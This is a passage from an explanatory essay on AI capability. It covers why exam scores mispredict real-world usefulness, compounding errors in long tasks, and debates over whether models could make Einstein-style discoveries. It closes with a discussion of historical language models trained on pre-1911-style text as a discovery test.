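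The two problems need different remedies. A hospital might make its chatbot ask more questions if patients can't describe their symptoms to it, but it needs a better model if the chatbot gives bad advice. Neither exams nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly the real participants would do, so a developer has to test with real people. Telling the two problems apart also matters in laboratory trials with novices, who may get less out of a model than experts would.

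The trial shows that we can't use a model's medical exam score to predict how much it will help an untrained user. It doesn't show that AI is useless in medicine, since a doctor would know which symptoms to mention and might recognise the right suggestion in a list.

### How errors compound

Long jobs are harder than exam questions partly because one early mistake can ruin everything after it. If a job has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and it never notices its mistakes, the chance of finishing without an error is pⁿ, provided that the steps are independent. For 20 steps at 95% each,

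0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

At 99% per step, the chance is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. On an exam with separate questions, the same improvement would raise the score by only 4 points. Compounding is therefore one way a small gain on a test can accompany a large gain at work. Both gains occurred between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but those results don't prove that compounding was the reason.

The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half is

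ln(0.5) / ln(p),

which is about 14 steps at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate lets the model handle jobs about ten times as long.

Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If an agent makes errors on 5% of steps but fixes four out of five errors, it leaves errors in only 1% of steps, and its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. Mazeika and colleagues found that many agents in 2025 failed because they couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building design or playing a game.

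Employers usually need a model to succeed much more than half the time. If a model makes errors at a constant rate during a job, the jobs it completes 99% of the time are only about 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. A model that completes 16-hour jobs half the time would then be 99% reliable only on jobs of about 14 minutes. Actual error rates aren't constant, but the calculation shows why a model with a long time horizon may still need supervision.

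### Which causes have weakened

Compounding errors have become much less of an obstacle. METR's time horizon had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, which in the simple calculation above would require the error rate per step to fall to about an eighth of what it was.

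The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of progress at the current pace. METR may also have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend, and the analysis couldn't rule this out.

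Models have also become better at handling missing context, though it is harder to say how fast. Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode 2.0 is almost 17 points higher than Fable 5.1's, but the benchmark dates only from October 2026 and also measures ordinary programming skill. The remaining failures matter more as people delegate larger jobs, because a wrong assumption can waste a day of the model's work instead of ten minutes.

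Progress has been slower on work whose success is hard to score automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for each attempt, and a computer can grade a program much more easily than a choice of research direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We can't tell how bad the first result is without knowing how many proposals from people the same researchers would have found useful.

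Forecasting shows that slow feedback needn't prevent progress. Questions may take months to resolve, yet the bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to a statistical tie in about a year. But forecasts eventually get a clear score, and developers can practise on thousands of past questions. Nobody has a comparable collection of research directions with the right choice marked.

We have the least evidence about users who can't get a model to give the answers it's capable of. Developers have probably gone from losing time with AI to saving it, but they are skilled users, and their tools improved along with the models. The Oxford trial tested models from 2024. Newer models may be better at getting users to supply a missing symptom, but a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show whether they are.

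## What Einstein's reasoning shows about discovery without experiment

Albert Einstein completed the general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in November 1915. In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, to see whether the Sun bent their light as much as the theory predicted. When asked what he would have done if the measurements had disagreed with the theory, Einstein said that he would have felt sorry for "the good Lord" and that the theory was correct.

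Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of superhuman AI, defended this answer in 2007. He went further in two 2008 essays, which are a common source for the idea that a strong enough reasoner needs very little data. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, instead uses Einstein to show what current models lack, as does Wolf. All three writers make claims about how Einstein worked, and historians have studied his notebooks and letters closely enough to check them.

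### How much evidence it takes to find a theory

Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking one hypothesis out of N equally likely ones takes log₂(N) bits. For a hundred million hypotheses, that is log₂(100,000,000) ≈ 26.6, or about 27 bits. A test that a wrong hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing provides only about 20 bits, so around a hundred wrong hypotheses would pass it along with the right one.

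| Bits of evidence | Wrong hypotheses expected to survive | Probability of the right one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 95 | 1% |
| 27 | 0.75 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

Most of the evidence is needed to narrow a hundred million candidates to a few, and a little more then makes the right one nearly certain. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein must have had most of his evidence before the eclipse, because otherwise he could not have picked the right equations out of so many possible ones. It would also be an odd coincidence if he had just enough evidence to think of the theory but too little to trust it.

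Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Einstein's Speed* where this evidence came from. Einstein had studied the other laws of physics and noticed what they had in common. For example, he thought that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room was moving. He then looked for a law of gravity with the same features. On this account, he was still relying on observations, namely those already used to establish the other laws.

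One gap in the argument is that Einstein may have been lucky. Suppose a thousand physicists each have 20 bits of evidence, and each commits to one of the hundred or so theories that the evidence hasn't ruled out. About ten of them will be right, although each had only a 1% chance, and those are the ones we remember. Yudkowsky grants that history favours people who were first, but replies that Einstein was right several times in a row. Two guesses with a 1% chance each would both be right only once in 10,000 tries. This is a fair reply, provided that we also count Einstein's failures, including one that lasted more than two years.

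### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky's other essay of 2008, is mostly a story. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The code is a series of pictures of another universe, about 4.2 million bits each and sent ten years apart, and scientists work out much of that universe's physics from the first few. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by "the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still think Newton's theory likelier. He adds that it might need only one frame to consider general relativity if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

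He accepts that the available data limit what anyone can infer. One new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. But he thinks the limit is far above what people have achieved. An uncompressed image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, far more than the 27 needed to pick one theory out of a hundred million. The number of bits matters less than whether any of them have anything to do with gravity.

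The computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in 2023 that hardly any do. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, so imagine a video of two falling apples, 0.1 kg each and half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

and each apple accelerates towards the other at

a = F / m = (2.7 × 10⁻¹²) / 0.1 = 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared.

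The post's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, so it gives five days, rather than about 30 hours, as the time the apples would take to meet in empty space. The error doesn't affect the point. Three frames of ordinary video span about a fifteenth of a second. In that time each apple moves about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres towards the other, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom, while an apple dropped from rest falls about 2 centimetres. A gentle breeze exerts about seven billion times as much force on an apple as the other apple's gravity does.

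The video therefore seems to count against Newton's theory, since it shows two masses that don't attract each other. To keep the theory, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object, about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view, has its centre thousands of kilometres away. titotal lists simpler explanations, such as a ground that pulls on everything with a constant force, or a camera on board an accelerating spaceship. The AI also couldn't see that gravity weakens with distance, because under Newton's law the apple's acceleration changes by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

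Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that somebody has to isolate the variable of interest, however intelligent the person or machine analysing the results. The post includes pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal reveals near the end are computer graphics. The software that made them used neither Newton's law nor Einstein's, so an AI that deduced either one would have been wrong about where the pictures came from.

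Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he said only that general relativity would be under consideration, and that a superintelligence could consider a great many hypotheses at once. They also argue that Newton's theory need not be the default. Einstein's equation fits on one short line when written in the language of curved geometry, so a mind familiar with that geometry might find the two theories about equally simple. They add that the pictures may contain more information than titotal allows. Shadows show where the light comes from, and colours and refraction give hints about the laws of light, which led Einstein to relativity. Even a computer-drawn apple is evidence of an artist, so the AI could consider which laws of physics allow artists to exist.

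The first answer makes the claim true but nearly empty, since an AI that lists every simple theory will list general relativity before it sees an apple. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method that *That Alien Message* takes as its standard, poses a problem for the answer about simplicity. It considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives more weight to simpler ones, meaning those with shorter programs. But a hypothesis has to predict the pixels, so its length includes a description of the camera, the apple and the planet as well as the law of gravity. "Things in this picture accelerate downwards" predicts the same pixels without describing a planet. The answer about light is better, but an ordinary camera records only three broad bands of colour, too coarse to show the spectral detail from which physicists learned how light and atoms behave.

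So titotal is right about the webcam, unless "considering" a theory only means being able to write it down. But as titotal also says, no real AI will have only a webcam to learn from. A language model starts with most of published physics, so Einstein, who started with the physics of his day, is a better comparison.

### What Einstein had to go on

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity fits Yudkowsky's picture well. Norton (2020) writes in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that the theory was encoded in nineteenth-century findings about electricity and magnetism, and that Einstein's quantum theory of light, from the same year, was encoded in then-recent measurements of heat radiation. Einstein got more out of these data than the people who had collected them.

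General relativity had less to go on. According to Norton, perhaps the most significant empirical guide was a result from the seventeenth century, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. In Newton's theory a body has an inertial mass mᵢ, which resists being pushed, and a gravitational mass m_g, which gravity pulls on. Its acceleration a in a gravitational field of strength g follows from

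mᵢa = m_g g, so a = (m_g / mᵢ)g.

Bodies fall at the same rate only if their inertial and gravitational masses are always in the same proportion, and Newton's theory gives no reason why they should be. Zahavy recounts that Newton checked this proportion to one part in a thousand, and that by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had checked it to one part in a billion.

A result that precise can provide many bits of evidence. If the ratio were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the chance of finding it within a billionth of 1 would be one in a billion, so the result would provide about 30 bits. This is a toy calculation, and the 30 bits would favour any theory in which the two masses are the same thing, not general relativity in particular. Still, Einstein had a great deal of evidence about gravity without doing any experiments himself.

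In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein found that gravity was the only part of physics he couldn't fit into the theory. When he tried the obvious fix, a body's rate of fall came to depend on its sideways speed and internal energy, which contradicted the old result that all bodies fall at the same rate. He then proposed what became the equivalence principle, which says that everything happens in a uniformly accelerating laboratory exactly as it would in a uniform gravitational field. In a rocket accelerating through empty space, released objects all seem to fall at the same rate because the floor is accelerating toward them.

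This is the accelerating spaceship that titotal offered as a rival explanation of the falling apples. Einstein took the fact that nobody inside could tell acceleration from gravity as a clue to what gravity is. But he knew that the match between the two held for every material anyone had tested, to one part in a billion. Webcam footage of two apples doesn't provide that evidence.

Einstein worked out from the equivalence principle that gravity slows clocks and bends light. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by only half the amount that his final theory gives. Eclipse expeditions set out to test this prediction before he found the mistake, and they would have refuted it if bad luck had not stopped them all.

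### The wrong theory of 1913

By 1912 Einstein had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, but he then discovered that it violated the conservation of momentum. He changed the theory to restore conservation, but the equivalence principle then held only in infinitely small regions. He also needed mathematics he didn't know. Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days, introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had started in the nineteenth century. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *History*, object to the legend of the lone genius because Einstein had so much help from friends and colleagues.

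The notebook from this collaboration survives. *Untying the Knot* (Janssen and Renn, 2004) describes how Einstein considered the field equations of general relativity in it about three years before he published them. He discarded them because he believed they conflicted with his other requirements, such as agreement with Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, which were wrong. The equivalence principle, the starting point of the whole project, failed completely in the new theory. Norton thinks it most plausible that Einstein knew this and did not say so.

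Einstein grew more confident in the wrong theory. In 1914 he published an argument that its equations were the only ones possible. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of that motion per century, about a hundredth of a degree, unexplained. The 1913 equations accounted for less than half of that amount. In September 1915 Einstein found that they also failed to treat rotation as he had intended, and in October he found a flaw in his 1914 argument.

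He went back to the mathematics he had abandoned and presented a paper to the Prussian Academy in each of four successive weeks in November. The third paper explained Mercury's 43 arcseconds. The fourth, on 25 November, contained the final equations:

Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present.

*Einstein's Speed* got this history wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein used Mercury only to check the finished theory, and that he made no mistakes along the way that needed further experimental evidence to correct. In a comment, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out the long detour and Mercury's part in ending it, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. But Mercury was only part of the reason the detour ended. Einstein had worked on the Mercury calculation with his friend Michele Besso in 1913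 and kept the theory anyway. Just before giving it up, he found two errors in his reasoning by checking his own work.

The detour is a stronger objection to the argument about certainty. Einstein was confident in both 1914 and 1919, but he was right only in 1919. Anyone who reasons that he must have had the evidence because he found the theory is relying on knowing that the theory is correct. If an AI proposed a new theory of gravity, we wouldn't know whether it was wrong, like Einstein in 1914, or right, like Einstein in 1919, however confident it was.

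Norton separates the grand principles that Einstein liked to talk about from the mundane requirements that he never gave up. The grand principles held up poorly. Einstein had hoped to show that a body's inertia comes entirely from the other masses in the universe, but the finished theory doesn't imply this, and he later dropped the idea. He had also demanded equations that keep their form in any coordinate system, and in 1917 Erich Kretschmann objected that a clever enough theorist can write almost any theory that way. The mundane requirements were that energy and momentum are conserved and that the theory agrees with Newton's where gravity is weak. Both requirements sum up centuries of measurement, and Norton argues that the principles couldn't have led Einstein to the theory without them.

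A substantial part of Yudkowsky's argument survives. Einstein narrowed an enormous range of possible theories to a few candidates with almost no new data, and one number that astronomers had known for decades was enough to show that he had finally chosen well. This took him eight years, with help, and a machine that could do the same in a week, in many fields at once, would change science.

Reasoning without experiment would work better in some fields than in others. Physics in 1907 had a small number of precise laws that resembled one another, but even in physics the method often failed. In 1867 William Thomson proposed that atoms are vortices in the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Physicists worked on this elegant theory for about twenty years before most gave it up. Einstein spent much of his later career searching unsuccessfully for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism,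 mainly by mathematical reasoning. Yudkowsky warns readers to remember the cases where reasoning without experiment failed, and recommends it only where experiments are too expensive or dangerous, or where someone badly wants to be first.

In biology, the missing facts are often specific. Whether a new drug will damage the liver may depend on how it binds to a protein that nobody has tested it against. A better reasoner can find the answer if existing data happen to be correlated with it. Otherwise, Yudkowsky's own limit applies, and someone has to do the experiment.

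### Whether models can "jump"

Zahavy thinks language models lack abduction, the step that produced the equivalence principle. He follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in distinguishing it from deduction and induction. Someone who knows that rain wets the street and hears rain can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who has seen many rainy days and wet streets can infer the rule by induction. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and proposes an explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and guesses that it has rained. In science, the explanation may be a rule that nobody has thought of before.

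In a letter to Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps by intuition from experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks those consequences against experience. Zahavy argues that the jump can't be induction, because Einstein had almost no unexplained data to generalise from. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything, and astronomers blamed Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost none to reduce. The jump can't be deduction either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that the jump was abduction, which Einstein managed by imagining what a person falling from a roof would feel. Language models have no such sensations, so Zahavy considers them "structurally incapable" of the jump.

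Zahavy concedes that a current model, given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, could plausibly derive general relativity. He also concedes that it might notice that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's idea of time, and that it could find mistakes like the one that delayed Einstein and Grossmann. AI proofs from 2026 don't refute his argument, since a proof can start from axioms that people already accept.

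Zahavy's argument works against the view he mainly attacks, that scientific discovery is only data compression. It is less convincing about what models can't do. Einstein did have an error to work on, though not one in predicting orbits. Special relativity and Newton's gravity contradicted each other, and the obvious repair contradicted the principle that all bodies fall at the same rate. Zahavy treats finding such a conflict as deduction, which models can do. He adds that a system driven by compression might have patched Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, rather than rebuild geometry, but human astronomers did propose Vulcan.

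The argument about errors also conflates how a system learns with what it can do afterwards. Nothing in Einstein's upbringing or in human evolution rewarded him for inventing curved spacetime. He applied general abilities, formed for other reasons, to a new problem. A trained model may or may not have such abilities, and we can't tell which just from the lack of a training signal for general relativity.

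The weakest step in Zahavy's argument is the inference that an AI without bodily sensation could not reason as Einstein did. Einstein had never fallen from a roof or stood in an accelerating rocket. He knew about such cases from ordinary experience and from the work of Galileo, Newton and Eötvös, whose results are in the books that models train on. The thought experiment can be stated in one plain sentence. Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a simulated environment in which an AI can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens. A language model that can write and run code can already build a crude version. It would contain only known physics, as Einstein's imagination did.

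Zahavy also says that the ARC-AGI puzzles, where a solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test the logical part of abduction. GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's harness, has since got nearly full marks on a later version of the puzzles. If these puzzles require abduction, models can do at least some of it, and they supposedly lack only the physical imagination.

So *LLMs can't jump* claims that language models have a structural incapacity but doesn't demonstrate it. A language model can produce any sentence, including a statement of the equivalence principle, so the obstacle would have to be in finding that sentence among the others and recognizing its value. To show that this obstacle exists, Zahavy would need a mathematical result about what these networks can learn, or a long record of failures by models that had everything Einstein had. He cites studies in which models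 struggled with arithmetic or fitted data without finding the underlying law. These failures are real, but they are failures of particular models in 2024 and 2025. He presents the work as a position paper, says that he is not a physicist and is not offering new history, and limits his proposal about simulation to the physical sciences.

Zahavy's account also overstates the importance of the jump. Einstein insisted that no reasonable person would have found the theory without the equivalence principle, and Norton agrees that it supplied the vital clue. But Einstein weakened the principle in 1912 and all but discarded it in 1913, and in the meantime conservation of energy and momentum guided the search. Zahavy also lists agreement with Newton's law among Einstein's requirements for the new theory, and that requirement needed no jump. A model that was poor at inventing principles but very good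 at working out and checking their consequences could have saved Einstein at least two of his eight years of work.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the direct test, which is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery.

### Good students and Einsteins

Wolf blames what we train and reward models to do, rather than how they are built. His essay responds to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf expects "yes-men on servers" if current trends continue, because models learn to give answers people already accept. He says a breakthrough means doing what Copernicus did when he put the Sun at the centre, against nearly everything he had been taught. In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he made the same point about Go, saying that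 mastering the game is impressive but inventing it would be the bigger challenge.

Some of Wolf's evidence is weak. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the university in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than the usual candidate, and did well in mathematics and physics. The study of mathematically precocious children is also evidence against Wolf's view, since even within the top 1% the higher scorers went on to accomplish more. Wolf is right that most excellent students don't become Einsteins, but that doesn't show that being a good student gets in the way of becoming one.

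His main example is special relativity, and he admires the courage it took to assume that light has the same speed for every observer. Norton tells the story differently. Einstein already wanted to keep two principles, that uniform motion has no effect on physical systems and that the speed of light is always the same. They seemed to contradict each other, because someone who chases a beam of light should see it slow down. After a conversation with Besso, he realised that both could be true if observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous.

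The formula for this is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, t′ is its time for another who moves at speed v, and c is the speed of light. Suppose two lamps 300,000 kilometres apart flash at the same moment for the first observer. For someone who travels along the line between them at 60% of the speed of light, the flashes are three quarters of a second apart.

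Einstein was boldest, then, in choosing which assumption to give up. He doubted absolute time but kept Maxwell's equations, and later he doubted Newton's gravity but kept the conservation of energy. A model that questioned everything in its training data would be useless, since nearly all the physics in it is right. Einstein's question resembled an exam question in that he had two well-supported statements and needed to find out how both could be true, but nobody had set it or could have told him that it had an answer.

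Henri Poincaré, one of the best mathematicians of the time, already had the variable t′, but according to Zahavy he regarded it as a fictitious time. Einstein said it was simply time. Poincaré didn't lack knowledge or technical skill, so a test of either would not have picked out the person who made the discovery. This is also good evidence for Wolf's narrower claim that exams with known answers don't measure the ability to see what a familiar result means.

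Wolf also cites CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses and which Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned into a gene-editing tool. He presents it as an example of seeing a quite different use for something already known. But the two scientists and their colleagues had to run experiments to find out which molecules the system needs and to show that they could direct it to cut chosen DNA. A model that produced the idea would still have needed someone to run those experiments.

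Wolf counts one or two such breakthroughs a year and regards most other scientific progress as noise. Even if models never produce such a breakthrough, they could still do most of what scientists do. Most new drugs, materials, machines and weapons come from people who apply known principles well, which Wolf says good students can do.

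## Test a model on discoveries made after its training data ends

A historical language model learns only from text written before a chosen date. If it finds something that scientists discovered after that date, it can't have copied the answer, provided no later text slipped into its training data. Demis Hassabis proposed a version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein had by 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

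### What the 1911 test would show

A model trained on a complete library from 1911 would already have special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces, the unexplained 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit and the equivalence principle, which Einstein had found in 1907. To reach general relativity, it would still have to explain gravity by curvature and find the right equations. If it succeeded, it would have completed a long and difficult search whose answer was nowhere in the library, which would disprove the view that models can only repeat their training data. This result wouldn't refute Zahavy's argument that language models can't make the jump to the equivalence principle, because the library already contains that principle. Testing his claim would require text that ends by about 1906.

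Hassabis's conclusion about AGI doesn't follow either, because a model with uneven abilities might discover general relativity and still make mistakes in office work that a clerk wouldn't make.

The examiners would also have chosen the problem, knowing it has a solution. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that in physics, formulating the question is often the discovery itself. They think current systems lack the judgement to tell which new ideas are worth years of work, partly because physicists rarely write down how they decide. A test that asks for a new theory of gravity does not measure that judgement.

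A failure would be harder to interpret. Physicists in 1911 could read the same journals as Einstein, and almost none of them came close, so a model could fail and still be as good as an excellent physicist. Shalyt and colleagues add that if models passed such tests but never produced comparable new theories, the obstacle might be in physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test.

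A more detailed version of the test appeared in Communications of the ACM in May 2026. Developers would submit their system's design and training procedure, and a committee of experts would then choose a discovery and assemble everything known before it. The system could ask for experiments. The experts would supply a result if it was available at the time or the equipment of the period could have produced it, and would otherwise refuse. Supplying results this way would allow tests in fields such as biology, where reasoning without new data soon stops producing progress. To pass, the system would have to reach a result formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

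Two details of this version need changing. The test ends as soon as the system asserts a wrong answer, and Einstein would have failed under that rule in 1913. The article also suggests asking a system with only pre-1905 knowledge to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905, so the question would reveal much of the answer, a kind of hint the article warns against.

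### Models that stop at 1900, 1913 and 1930

The attempts so far have used small models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them with Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
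| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | – | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to running Hassabis's test. He trained GPT-1900 on a collection of text that he had filtered to keep out later material. At that stage a model can only continue text, so he used replies written by modern models to teach it to answer questions. He also used a modern model as a judge in training. He then gave GPT-1900 some of the observations and ideas that led to quantum theory and relativity.

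One of his prompts concerned blackbody radiation, the glow of a hot object. Nineteenth-century physics implied that the glow should contain unlimited energy at short wavelengths, which it plainly doesn't. Max Planck solved the problem in 1900 by assuming that energy comes in packets of size hf, where f is the frequency and h is a constant. Another prompt concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons, but only light of a higher frequency gives each electron more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by treating light itself as packets, so that an electron leaves with an energy of at most

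E = hf − W,

where W is the energy it needs to escape from the metal.

GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Science and Technology Daily report on a Nature article. This sounds close to Einstein's idea, but it led to nothing further. Books from before 1900 also describe Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the model may have been restating an old idea. Einstein's advance was the formula, which experimenters could test. For general relativity, Hla gave the model the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein, but it still mostly failed. Hla thinks the model was probably repeating plausible words.

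Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest asking their model for later inventions, such as a helicopter patented in 1935, but report no such attempt. Instead, they tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. They showed the models a few short programs as examples and gave them 100 tries at each HumanEval problem. The models solved only problems that needed one line or a small change to an example. In one case, Talkie was given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improved slowly as they got larger, but did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code.

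Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model in the summer of 2026 at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They don't seem to have released it. That September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter Talkie as one of the largest historical models.

### Too little old text

Historical models are small largely because so little old text is available. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT of late 2022, though a 1911 cutoff would leave less text.

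Much of this text also contains mistakes made by the software that converted it from scanned pages, which make it harder to learn from. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on text from conventional conversion software achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer conversion software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

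The language of the training text also matters for the 1911 test. TypewriterLM was trained on English text, 97.7% of it from a collection of Harvard's library books and only 0.13% from the Royal Society's scientific papers, but Einstein published in German. A model that wasn't trained on his 1905 and 1907 papers can't be used to run Hassabis's test, even if its cutoff date is right.

### Later facts that get in

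A few documents from after the cutoff can ruin the test if they get into the training data. An early version of Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. The current version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its training text is supposed to end in 1930.

Some leaks come from old books with modern introductions, and others from wrong dates in library catalogues. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series. The catalogue had dated these volumes by the year their series began. This misdating is a serious problem for physics, where discoveries usually appear in journals. Nature began in 1869 and covered the 1919 eclipse results, so a filter that relied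 on starting dates would let those results through.

Researchers often check a model's cutoff by measuring the probability it assigns to descriptions of events from different years. Historical models assign lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff, while a modern model shows no such drop. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, found that the probabilities also dropped in models of old text that had no cutoff at the date in question, including one trained on a collection that contained the history used for the test.

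Asking a model about later events is a more direct way to check for leaks. GPT-1900 gave no fully correct answers to 1,246 such questions, and Talkie gave none to 1,025. But Talkie's makers had already found leaks in it, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a model is free of them.

The test misses leaks partly because these models remember so little. GPT-1900 gave fully correct answers about only 5.6% of events from before its cutoff. Suppose that 1% of the later events had leaked into its training data, and that it remembered them equally well. We would expect

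1,246 × 0.01 × 0.056 ≈ 0.7

correct answers, so the test would find nothing about half the time. A stronger model would remember more of what leaked, which would make the leaks easier to find but also more likely to help it cheat.

A modern model used as a judge in training can also leak knowledge, even if every training document is old. After training with Claude as a judge, an early version of Talkie wrote in lists, like a modern website. Similarly, a judge trained on texts about relativity could steer a model towards it. Each yes-or-no verdict can carry one bit of evidence, so a few dozen verdicts on the test question could in principle be enough to lead the model to the answer. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by training TypewriterLM on answers built almost entirely from words in pre-1913 passages, although modern models helped select the examples.

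### Prompts that point to the answer and judges that accept vague ones

Physicists in 1900 knew of many puzzling results and couldn't tell which would overturn their theories. A prompt that lists only the important ones solves part of the problem for the model. A fairer prompt would also include results that turned out to be measurement errors or to have ordinary explanations.

Vague answers are easy to mistake for discoveries when the reader knows what came later. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a model produces a promising phrase once in a hundred answers, the chance of at least one such phrase in 300 answers is

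1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Examiners should report every answer the model gives and decide in advance what counts as a pass. For the photoelectric effect, they could require the model to state that the energy of each packet of light is proportional to the light's frequency.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the past. A judge compares each answer with an authentic one from the period and, for harder questions, with deliberately wrong or unsuitable answers too. The same method could show whether a judge of physics answers prefers the model's hint of quantum theory to something a physicist wrote in the 1890s.

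Examiners can also test a model without a judge by writing down the correct theory and several rivals from the period, then measuring which one the model gives the highest probability. Underwood and colleagues found that historical models did best when scored by the probability they gave to authentic answers, but couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers. A historical model might therefore favour the right theory without being able to state it. This would be a weaker test than Hassabis's, though, because recognising a theory is much easier than inventing it.

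### Why a modern model can't just forget

A modern model would be strong enough for the test if it could ignore everything after 1911. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) used forecasting questions to test whether models can do this when told to. It compared nine models' forecasts of events they had been told to forget with their forecasts of events that came after their training. If the instruction worked, both sets of forecasts would be about equally accurate. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars. General relativity is also famous, so telling a model to ignore it would probably work poorly too.

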